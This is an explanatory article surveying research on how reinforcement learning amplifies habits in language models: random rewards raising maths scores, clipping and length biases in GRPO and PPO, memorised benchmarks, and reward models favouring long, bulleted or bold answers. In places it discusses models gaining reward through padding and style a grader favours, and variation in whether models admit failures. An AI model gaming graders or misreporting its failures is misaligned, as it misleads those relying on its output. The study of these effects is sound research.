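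Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) describe the closest published test in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on examples in which "Thanks for the question." sometimes appeared, with nothing in the prompt to determine when. They then used reinforcement learning, with a variant of GRPO that rewarded only success, to teach the model to combine four numbers into a target number. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across repeated runs.

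They then tied the same phrase to a marker in the prompt, so that the model should use it after "Marker: A" and omit it after "Marker: B". This time, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. The mathematics of drift may explain this. Luck moves a habit's logit in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is close to zero when the model almost always or almost never uses the phrase on a given prompt, and much larger when it uses the phrase at random.

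The paper mainly studies whether a model admits that it has failed to solve a problem, and this behaviour followed a similar pattern. Over 20 runs, the success rate ended between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ended between 26% and 90%. The average admission rate changed little, from 68% before training to 63% afterwards, with ten runs finishing above the starting level and ten below. Chance reinforcement would produce this kind of wide scatter around a nearly constant average.

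Feng and colleagues also restarted training from a saved halfway point, changing only the random sampling that followed. In the most extreme of eight such tests, ten continuations ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%, so the outcome was still undecided halfway through training.

One series of experiments tested misplaced credit directly. An admission of failure appears only in wrong answers, so it receives a negative advantage whenever other answers to the same prompt are right. Shielding the admission from this penalty raised its frequency by 19 percentage points on average in a pilot with three pairs of runs. In follow-up experiments with up to 20 pairs, however, shielding did not reliably reduce the differences between runs. The penalty for wrong answers can therefore affect how common admissions are, but it does not explain why their frequency varies between runs.

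This is the best evidence so far that chance can reshape an unrewarded habit in a language model. It comes mostly from small models on narrow tasks, and smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread. The thank-you phrase might also have slightly affected the model's success, which resampling could check. No published study has yet run the full test, with a planted neutral trait, several starting rates, many seeds and a shuffled-reward control.

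### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Rewriting a finished answer | Resampling from where the behaviour begins | Training on shuffled rewards | Planting the behaviour and training many times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance reinforcement | Score does not change | Reward does not change | Grows in some runs, shrinks in others | Final rates scatter around the starting rate |
| Hitchhiking | Score does not change | Reward does not change | No consistent growth | Grows if planted mainly in good answers, shrinks if planted mainly in bad ones |
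| Unintended reward | Score rises | Reward rises, but quality does not | No consistent growth | Grows in most runs, whichever answers it accompanied |
| Update bias | Score does not change | Reward does not change | May grow consistently, depending on the kind of bias | Changes in the same direction in most runs, and differently under another formula |
| Real usefulness | No change if the grader checks only the final answer | Reward and quality both rise | No consistent growth | Grows in most runs, and helps accuracy |

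No single column separates all five. For example, rewriting and resampling give the same results for chance reinforcement and hitchhiking, and only repeated training can distinguish them. Separating unintended reward from real usefulness requires a measure of quality independent of the grader, such as careful human checking.

### Small effects and hard problems

"No change" in the table means no change large enough to detect, and small effects take a great many answers. Suppose a habit raises accuracy from 49% to 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs

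$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

answers with the habit and as many without it. The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, and 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a right-or-wrong result near 50% accuracy. Halving the difference quadruples the number. If the habit occurs naturally in only a tenth of answers, the total rises from 19,600 to about 54,500.

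Each of Feng and colleagues' runs generated 9,600 answers. Even if half of them had contained some habit, a 2-point difference between answers with and without it would have been significant in the training log only about half the time. Yet by the drift calculation, a correlation of that size would have affected the habit about twice as much as luck. Training can therefore respond to differences that the log is too small to detect reliably.

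Using the same questions in both groups helps, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. If the model solves half the questions 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, about 3,500 answers per group are enough.

The average effect can also understate a benefit that is confined to hard problems. A habit that adds 10 points on the hardest fifth of questions and nothing on the rest has an average effect of 2 points. Testing it on that fifth alone would take fewer than 400 answers per group. The experimenter has to choose the hard questions in advance, because a search through many subsets will turn up a few differences by luck. Bogdan and colleagues used ten problems of middling difficulty, so their results cannot show which sentences matter on problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.

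A habit's effect on reward may also change during training. Rechecking each line might help a model that makes many mistakes but do nothing once it makes few. Rechecking would then look like a superstition in a test of the finished model, even though it had earlier increased reward. The experimenter therefore also needs to test checkpoints saved while the habit was growing.

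## Random and incorrect rewards that raised maths scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on maths problems with spurious rewards, meaning rewards unrelated or even opposed to correctness. One model improved nearly as much as it did when they rewarded right answers. This was surprising because rewards that ignore what an answer contains should not, on average, make a model more accurate. Training had evidently strengthened something that the rewards did not measure, and researchers still disagree about what it was and why training strengthened it.

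### The rewards and the results

The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters that Alibaba had specialised for maths. At each of 300 steps, the team took 64 problems, sampled 16 answers to each and made eight GRPO updates, with no KL penalty. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% on it before training. The runs differed mainly in the rule for giving rewards.

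| What earned a reward | Change in MATH-500 accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The true answer | +29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | +27.1 |
| The true answer, with a single training problem | +26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any final answer in a box | +13.8 |

Shao and colleagues had the untrained model attempt each problem 64 times to find its most common answer. For the wrong-answer reward, they kept only the problems on which the most common answer was wrong and rewarded answers that matched it. With 500 test problems, the standard error of a score is about 2 points, so luck in the choice of test problems cannot explain gains this large.

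Most of these rewards carry some useful information. A majority answer is often right. A wrong answer that the model gives often may be close to the right one, so rewarding it can still reinforce mostly sound working. The majority, wrong-answer and box rewards also require the model to finish its solution and state a result. The coin flip has none of these properties, so its effect on scores is the hardest to explain.

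Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points whether each answer had a 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a random reward, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, only about one of the 64 problems in each step would have had a rewarded answer and so contributed to training. When the chance was zero, the model did not change.

Other model families responded differently. The accuracy of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and rose clearly only with rewards based on true answers. Meta's Llama 3 models mostly stayed flat or got worse. Models that had already been through reinforcement learning, such as Alibaba's finished version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained little from any reward, including the one based on true answers.

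### Solutions written as code

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that Qwen2.5-Math had and the other models lacked. They found that 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although it could not run the code and instead predicted the output as ordinary text. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

With most of the rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. True rewards also raised the share at first, but it fell as the model became better at solving problems in words.

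Two further experiments suggest that using code helped the model answer correctly. The correlation alone couldn't show this, since the model might use code mainly on easier problems. In the first experiment, making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. In the second, the model was trained with a reward only for the string "python". After 20 steps, more than 99% of its answers contained code, and accuracy again improved. The benefit depended on the model's earlier training, since the same opening sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

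By a rough estimate, more frequent use of code could explain about half of the 21.4-point coin-flip gain. If code answers stayed 60.9% accurate and other answers 28.0%, raising the share of code from 65% to 95.6% would bring overall accuracy to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points. The rest must come from code or non-code answers becoming more accurate, or from a larger benefit on the problems where the model switched to code.

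Shao and colleagues also tested whether code explained the gains. When they rewarded boxed answers only if the responses contained no Python, the gain disappeared. When they added the same condition to the wrong-answer reward, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before, though it shrank on harder tests. Other changes must therefore have helped too. One candidate is a drop in repetition, because Qwen2.5-Math tended to get stuck repeating itself, and answers with code often avoided this. Rewarding any answer in which no string appeared more than ten times also improved the model's accuracy.

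### Clipping bias

None of this explains why rewarding answers at random would make code more common. Most rewarded answers contained code, but so did most unrewarded ones, so the pushes toward and away from code should cancel on average, like those on the tic in the earlier calculation. In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues suggested clipping as one possible cause but left the mechanism open. In the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and call the effect clipping bias.

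With the usual limit of $\epsilon = 0.2$, the effect of clipping on a token depends on $w$, the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling:

- If $w$ is above 1.2, clipping blocks the upward pushes from answers with a positive advantage but lets through the downward pushes from answers with a negative one.
- If $w$ is below 0.8, clipping blocks the downward pushes and lets through the upward ones.
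- If $w$ is between these limits, clipping blocks nothing, and random pushes cancel on average.

Let $\mu = P(A>0)\,\mathbb{E}[A \mid A>0]$ be the average contribution of the positive advantages. Random advantages average zero, so the negative ones contribute $-\mu$. The average push on the ratio is then proportional to

$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } w < 1-\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le w \le 1+\epsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } w > 1+\epsilon \end{cases}$$

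Clipping tends to bring a token's probability back when it has moved too far in either direction. Likely tokens cannot reach the upper limit, which creates a bias.

| Probability at sampling | Average push is upward below | Average push is downward above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02, which is impossible |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

The likely token can receive the upward push but never the downward one, whereas the unlikely token receives the downward push as soon as its probability rises by 0.4 percentage points. Shao and colleagues argue that repeated updates of this kind concentrate probability on what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes writing code.

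This derivation treats each token separately, but the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1. If the likely token rises from 0.85 to 0.90, its alternatives together fall from 0.15 to 0.10. If they shrink in proportion, each has a ratio of new to old probability of 0.67, so clipping pushes them back up and the likely token back down. The bias towards likely tokens is therefore weaker than the two limits alone suggest, and its size has to be measured experimentally.

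Shao and colleagues tested the idea by training without clipping. In some runs they deleted it from the formula. In others they made only one update per set of answers, by using larger batches or sampling fewer answers, so clipping had no effect. Random rewards raised both accuracy and the share of answers that used code when clipping was active, but neither rose reliably without it. The average probability of the model's tokens also increased with clipping and stayed about constant without it.

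Results varied enormously across the runs with clipping removed, and some runs reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per set were steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems, learning rate and clipping limit, but reached the opposite conclusion. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training.

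They also derived a bound for these settings, which implies that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This still leaves room for clipping bias. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages zero, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while the total from a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. A bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would match it after about 290 updates, and Shao and colleagues' main runs made 2,400. The true bias could, however, be much smaller than the bound allows.

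The unclipped runs are better evidence, because clipping can't explain a gain in them. Chen and colleagues found that clipping lowered the model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many continuations and low when it concentrates on a few. Entropy rose without clipping, yet accuracy could improve in either case. If so, the gain doesn't require the model to concentrate on continuations it already favoured, even if clipping has that effect.

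They argue that strong models benefit from random rewards and weak ones do not. They point to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of unclipped training, before the updates became unstable and accuracy collapsed. It also improved with clipping. Some of the gain may come from finishing sooner, because the experiment cut answers off at 8,192 tokens and models of this kind write long answers. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little when the training problems were harder.

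The mathematics behind this explanation does not predict improvement. Chen and colleagues calculate how much credit random rewards take away from right answers, compared with accurate rewards. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers are right, the average loss is

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

For 16 answers, this loss is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are. The loss equals the credit that accurate rewards would have given the right answers, so random rewards leave them with zero credit on average. A smaller loss is therefore not an advantage for the stronger model. The loss is also 1.75 when only two answers are right. The calculation can explain why training is smoother for a model that is nearly always right, but not why its accuracy would go up.

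### Memorised test problems

The gain might also have come from answers the model had already memorised. MATH-500 had been on the internet for years, and Alibaba trained Qwen on enormous amounts of web text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was published after Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

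This is overwhelming evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500, but it does not by itself show that random rewards worked by getting Qwen to recall the answers. Wu and colleagues therefore built a test from randomly generated arithmetic expressions, such as sums of fractions and squares, with five or ten steps. They trained on 700 of these problems and tested on another 300. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and performance collapsed when they inverted the rewards so that worse answers scored higher.

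The comparison changed more than the novelty of the test. The model trained on arithmetic instead of competition problems, and the accurate reward gave partial credit for near misses because exact matches were too rare. A habit such as writing code may also help less when the hard part is working out long decimals without a calculator. The result shows that random rewards do not improve every kind of mathematical work, but it does not distinguish memory from the other explanations.

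The 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME), with 30 problems each, allow a cleaner comparison because the training stayed the same. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the 2024 problems but none of the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's release. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised its score on the 2024 exam by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On the 2025 exam, all rewards other than the true one changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and true rewards raised it clearly more. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so could differences in content between two sets of 30 problems.

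Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorised answers using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of problem and answer. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. Yan and colleagues interpreted the Qwen result as the model forming a shortcut from a problem to a stored answer, which somewhat weakened its general grasp of language.

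They also copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see where this reproduced the accuracy gain. The effect was strong up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21, which suggests the decisive signal is in place by layer 21. They could raise or lower the model's performance on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this part of the network.

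These experiments identify a mechanism that matters for the gain, but Yan and colleagues chose their examples in a way that assumed part of the conclusion. They treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem the model solved because it had switched to code or stopped repeating itself would also count as leaked. The comparison with Llama is not very informative either, since Llama had little or no improvement to restore.

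Wu and colleagues' results on MinervaMath, a set of 272 science and maths questions, fit the memory explanation badly. They chose this test because it was one of the two on which spurious rewards had changed accuracy most. But when they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question, it completed only one of them (0.37%). The model could have learned the answers without the exact wording. If it had not, then large gains are possible on problems that it had not memorised.

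Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, although a stored answer would then be wrong. When they told the same problem as a different story, the model stopped using code. It seems to have memorised a method for problems that look a certain way, as well as many individual solutions. On this view, the use of code and the contamination both come from the same training text. Wu and colleagues saw this directly when some of the model's completions of half-finished problems contained valid Python.

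Memorisation alone does not explain why random rewards raised scores. A model that had memorised an answer should have been able to give it before training with random rewards, and those rewards contain no information about which answers it knows. Wu and colleagues therefore rely on clipping bias. They argue that clipping strengthens a memorised answer if it already has a high probability, but does little for tokens in new arithmetic problems, whose probabilities are nearer 0.5. The objections to clipping therefore apply to their account too.

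### Starting scores that were too low

A gain also looks larger if the starting score is understated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular 2025 papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same untrained models. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below the official or standardised result for the untrained one. Chandak and colleagues attribute the difference to factors such as the wording of the prompt, limits on answer length, and programs that failed to recognise correct answers.

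They acknowledge that some of their comparisons are uneven, because Alibaba's official scores come from prompts that include worked examples, while many of the papers gave the model only the problem. Still, adding a few examples to a prompt requires no training, and training that improves reasoning ought to raise scores more than the examples do.

Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training came from recovering accuracy lost to the prompt format. Base models learn from plain text, but the experiments wrapped each problem in a chat assistant's template, which substantially lowered the model's accuracy. The researchers did not think this explained everything, since random rewards still had different effects on Qwen and Llama.

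Shao and colleagues' own results show how sensitive the starting score was. They tried five prompts on the untrained model.

| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy | Answers in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Long instructions from an evaluation study | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Short instructions from another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
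| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The last prompt was "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use to fill a page. The Spurious Rewards team's blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that this text raised the score by 19.4 points, despite having no relevance to maths. Training on random rewards brought the model to 70.8%, only 2 points higher than the prompt did. Other meaningless prompts did not always help, so finding this one was partly luck.

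Readable formatting can explain some of the gain. Under the default prompt, 49.4% of all answers were right and 78.9% were readable, so about 62.6% of the readable answers were right. If the unreadable answers had been readable and equally accurate, the score would have risen by 13.2 points, close to the 13.8 that came from rewarding boxes. But the unreadable answers may have been less accurate. The "Math Problem:" prompt raised accuracy even though it made fewer answers readable, so format cannot be the only factor.

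The default prompt gave the lowest score of the five, so random changes to the model may have had more room to raise its accuracy than to lower it. Updates with no preferred direction could then raise accuracy on average, much as the placeholder text did. This effect would not need clipping, which would fit the gains that Chen and colleagues saw without clipping.

If this is right, random rewards should help less when training begins from a better prompt. Shao and colleagues report that models trained with the default prompt, the "Math Problem:" prompt and the short instructions ended at similar accuracy, so training must have added less when the starting prompt was better. This supports the idea but does not prove it, because any limit on what the model can achieve would have the same effect.

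### Narrow and broad training prompts

Clay and colleagues propose that the result depends on how varied the training prompts are. They gave each answer a random reward between 0 and 1 and compared training on a narrow set of 100 maths problems with training on a broad set of 10,000 prompts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the broad set came from real conversations with chatbots. The model's accuracy on maths tests rose after training on the narrow set, but after training on the broad set it barely changed on one test and fell on another.

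They ran the same comparison on OLMo 3, starting from a version trained on example answers but not with reinforcement learning.

| Test of OLMo 3 | Before training | After about 400 steps on 100 maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86% | about 32% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | about 65% | 62% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | about 79% | 77% |

Random rewards therefore made OLMo 3 worse at the subject it trained on but left its other abilities mostly intact. On the broad set of 10,000 prompts, its scores on all three tests fell sharply at about the same point in training, while its entropy jumped. On the narrow set, its entropy fell slightly, meaning the model became somewhat more certain as its maths got worse.

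Clay and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model samples. They argue that on a narrow set, random rewards fall mostly on the answers the model already gives most often, so training reinforces them. This helps if those answers are usually right, as with Qwen, and does harm if they are wrong. On a broad set, training rewards all kinds of behaviour equally and gradually erases what the model has learned.

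The first step has the same weakness as the tempting explanation for code, because common answers also receive more of the below-average scores. Any net effect must therefore come from something else, such as clipping or luck. The results for OLMo 3 are also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because a model that solves 86% of grade-school problems usually gives right answers. They are equally hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' claim that strong models benefit, unless the 100 training problems were much harder for OLMo 3 than the test.

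The two sets differed in both size and subject, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. With 100 problems, the model sees each one many times, and the effects of random rewards on the same problem can add up. Clay and colleagues think this repetition drives the model towards its existing habits. But Shao and colleagues trained a model with random rewards on 19,200 prompts drawn from a large collection of maths problems, and it still improved, so the gain does not require a tiny training set. Training on 10,000 maths problems and on 100 varied conversations would separate the effects of size and subject.

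A simpler explanation for the contrast between the models would be that Qwen2.5-Math-7B started in a poor state. It initially performed well below the level a better prompt could bring out, while OLMo 3 had already learned to answer properly, so its performance could fall much further. Chance may also have contributed, because a single run on random rewards can end far from the average, as one of Mao and colleagues' runs did.

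### Superstition or an existing tendency

Shao and colleagues' runs with clipping improved consistently, and the habit that became more common was the one the model already used in most of its answers. Superstition in Skinner's sense should produce different habits in different runs, so this result points to update bias instead. It is closer to the shared habits of Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons.

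The runs without clipping are closer to superstition. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, some of these runs ended with high accuracy and others with low accuracy, as would be expected from chance reinforcement. If code became common in one of them because it happened to coincide with rewards, that would be superstition in Skinner's sense, even though the habit was useful.

Unlike random rewards, rewards for boxed answers and for particular wrong answers depended on what the model wrote. A response that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit never gets to a boxed answer. Responses with code were less prone to repetition, so writing code probably helped the model earn the reward. The gain from rewarding boxed answers vanished when Shao and colleagues stopped rewarding responses that contained Python, which supports this reading. The model wrote code more often because doing so helped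 it earn the reward, and its accuracy rose as a side effect.

The evidence best supports the view that training with random rewards amplified tendencies the model already had, and that those tendencies happened to help on these tests. How much clipping contributed is unresolved, because the two groups that tested it disagree. The latest version of the paper similarly describes the improvements as amplified habits rather than new ability. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include runs with spurious rewards as a control, because doing no better than random rewards is weak evidence for a new training method.

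Random rewards don't depend on whether a habit helps or harms accuracy. A version of OLMo 2 that had learned from example answers wrote code for 98% of the MATH-500 problems, but it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% of the time in words. Its accuracy fell when Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers or particular wrong answers. When they gave the same rewards only to answers without Python, accuracy rose by 8.9 points with the boxed-answer reward and 5.5 points with the wrong-answer reward.

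## Long answers, lists and stock words

Long answers, bulleted lists and words like "delve", which readers complain about, may have spread because graders such as reward models score them higher. They would then be cases of unintended reward rather than superstition, since chance does not consistently favour one style. Update bias can also favour a style, and length is the best-documented example.

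### How much of the gain was length

Early users of preference training noticed that it made answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from this training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference judgments: WebGPT, in which people compared answers to general questions; Stack, which used upvotes on technical questions and answers; and RLCD, which consisted of conversations with automatically generated preferences.

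The team grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
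| Share of the reward gain that length does not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, ordinary reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The WebGPT figure is rough because few answers the model wrote before training were as long as those it wrote after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the two sets of answers closer in length, the share that length did not explain was 15%. On Stack, the starting answers were already near the length limit, so the model had little room to gain by writing more.

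For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest score to answers of a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. This worked about as well as the real reward model. The judges, OpenAI models imitating human annotators, may have favoured long answers too.

Training on the length reward changed more than length. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. Answers from the model trained on the length reward were shorter, averaging 118 tokens, but won 56%. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Some of the added length may therefore have been useful.

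### Whether the grader rewards length itself

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. The longer answer won in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models trained on these pairs depended much more on length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

If the grader causes the growth, changing the grader should change the length. Singhal and colleagues tested this by removing pairs from the data until longer and shorter answers won equally often. As unintended reward would predict, the model trained with the new grader on Stack wrote answers of 148 tokens, down from 203 before training. The judges preferred these answers to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Balancing the data worked less well elsewhere. On RLCD the correlation with length hardly fell,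 and on WebGPT the grader's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

A correlation with length could still come from the extra information in long answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to make answers wordier without adding information. Graders chose the wordier version 60% of the time, so they do seem to reward padding, but less strongly than the raw correlations suggest.

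Developers have since tried to remove the bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined several reward models trained to ignore length and found some overcorrection. But *Reward Bias Substitution* cites studies up to 2026 that still find a correlation between length and reward, and warns that fixing one bias can push training towards another. People sometimes prefer the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* assembled 1,000 pairs in which a person had rejected an answer at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted.

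### The length bias in GRPO

Answers also grow longer when the reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer, which does not score style. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, wrote steadily longer answers during training. Many people took this as a sign of developing reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that GRPO's division by length could also be responsible.

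In the earlier example of update bias, each token of a wrong answer had a weight of −0.01 if the answer had 100 tokens and −0.001 if it had 1,000. The weights add up to −1 in both cases, but the difference in weight per token matters at the token where a short answer and a long one diverge.

Suppose the model has made a mistake from which it will not recover. Its next token leads either to a short ending, for 100 tokens in all, or to a long one, for 1,000. Let $q$ be the probability of the long ending. Sampling the long ending pushes its logit down by $0.001(1-q)$, while sampling the short one pushes the long ending's logit up by $0.01q$. The average push on the long ending is

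$$-q(1-q)\frac{1}{1000} + (1-q)\,q\,\frac{1}{100} = 0.009\,q(1-q)$$

This is positive, so training makes the long ending more likely even though it never succeeds. Without the division by length, the two terms would be equal and opposite. After a correct solution the signs reverse, and training favours the short ending.

The bias is weaker when the model commits to a length before the outcome is settled. If long and short answers then succeed equally often, the advantages average zero for both, so the pushes for and against each length cancel however the lengths are weighted. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because right and wrong answers contribute about equally. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

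One should therefore expect modest growth in length, mainly in wrong answers. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while right ones stayed at 212. But the test had only 100 questions, and the questions a model still gets wrong after training may be harder and need longer answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a related fine-tuning method also produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers.

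### The correction and its results

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected formula called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides every answer's loss by the same constant instead of by the answer's length, and uses $r_i - \text{mean}(r)$ as the advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation.

They compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths problems with each. Under both, answers got longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter.

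The later growth under GRPO therefore looks like update bias. The early growth also occurred with the corrected formula, so it needs another explanation. A good candidate is that longer answers were useful, since accuracy was rising at the time. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, and this might affect length as well. Changing one term at a time would separate the two effects.

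Liu and colleagues inspected five popular open-source PPO programs and found that all of them divided the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's published formula does not. Longer answers in PPO runs are therefore weaker evidence than they had seemed that the growth in length is not peculiar to GRPO.

Dr. GRPO has since become a standard remedy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends it when answers get longer but not more accurate, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing both divisions makes the updates noisier.

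### Longer answers to problems the model never solves

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object that Liu and colleagues consider only the division by length. A longer answer also has more tokens to penalise, so its total penalty does not necessarily shrink. They are right about the total, but the bias derived above remains because it depends on the weight of the single token where the answers diverge.

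In their account of GRPO, a negative advantage makes the token that ends a wrong answer less likely, so the model keeps writing. When the model continues and still fails, the update also makes continuing less likely. With equal weights the two effects cancel on average, so the penalty on ending a wrong answer does not by itself create a bias.

Their argument about PPO is stronger. Many PPO programs make credit fade with distance from the end of the answer. If the network that predicts rewards changes its estimate little from token to token, a token $k$ places before the end has an advantage of about $\lambda^k R$. Here $R$ is the reward minus the network's last prediction, and $\lambda$ is often 0.95. The average over an answer of $T$ tokens is roughly

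$$\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With $R=-0.5$, this is −0.1 for 100 tokens and −0.01 for 1,000. The token that ends a wrong answer receives the full −0.5, while a token 100 places earlier receives about −0.003. Training therefore discourages stopping much more than it discourages continuing. The effect disappears if the network learns to predict the failure, because $R$ then approaches zero.

Fatemi and colleagues tested this on four olympiad problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had never solved in many attempts. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, yet the answers grew longer as training reduced the loss. Longer answers could not have earned a higher reward, because all the rewards were equal, and they had not helped the model solve any of the problems. Update bias is therefore the natural explanation, although the experiment covers only one small model and four problems.

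GRPO had the opposite effect on problems of this kind. Equal rewards gave every answer an advantage of zero. This left only the KL penalty, and the answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues think this happened because short answers receive a smaller penalty.

They then used PPO to train two reasoning models further on eight problems that the models could sometimes solve. The smaller model's average response length over four tests fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The average rose because accuracy increased by 12.5 points on science and engineering questions, though it fell by 1 to 3 points on the three maths tests. Much of the original length was therefore unnecessary, but some of it may have helped with maths.

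### Lists and bold type

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took 200 answers with a given feature, removed only that feature, and recorded how often each grader preferred the original. A grader with no preference would pick the original about 50% of the time.

| Grader | Bold type | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% |
| FsfairX reward model | 96% | 69% | 15% |
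| OffsetBias reward model | 78% | 84% | 28% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 98% | 51% | 55% |

The graders agreed on bold type but not on emojis, so a model could pick up different habits depending on which grader scored it. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, had a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists.

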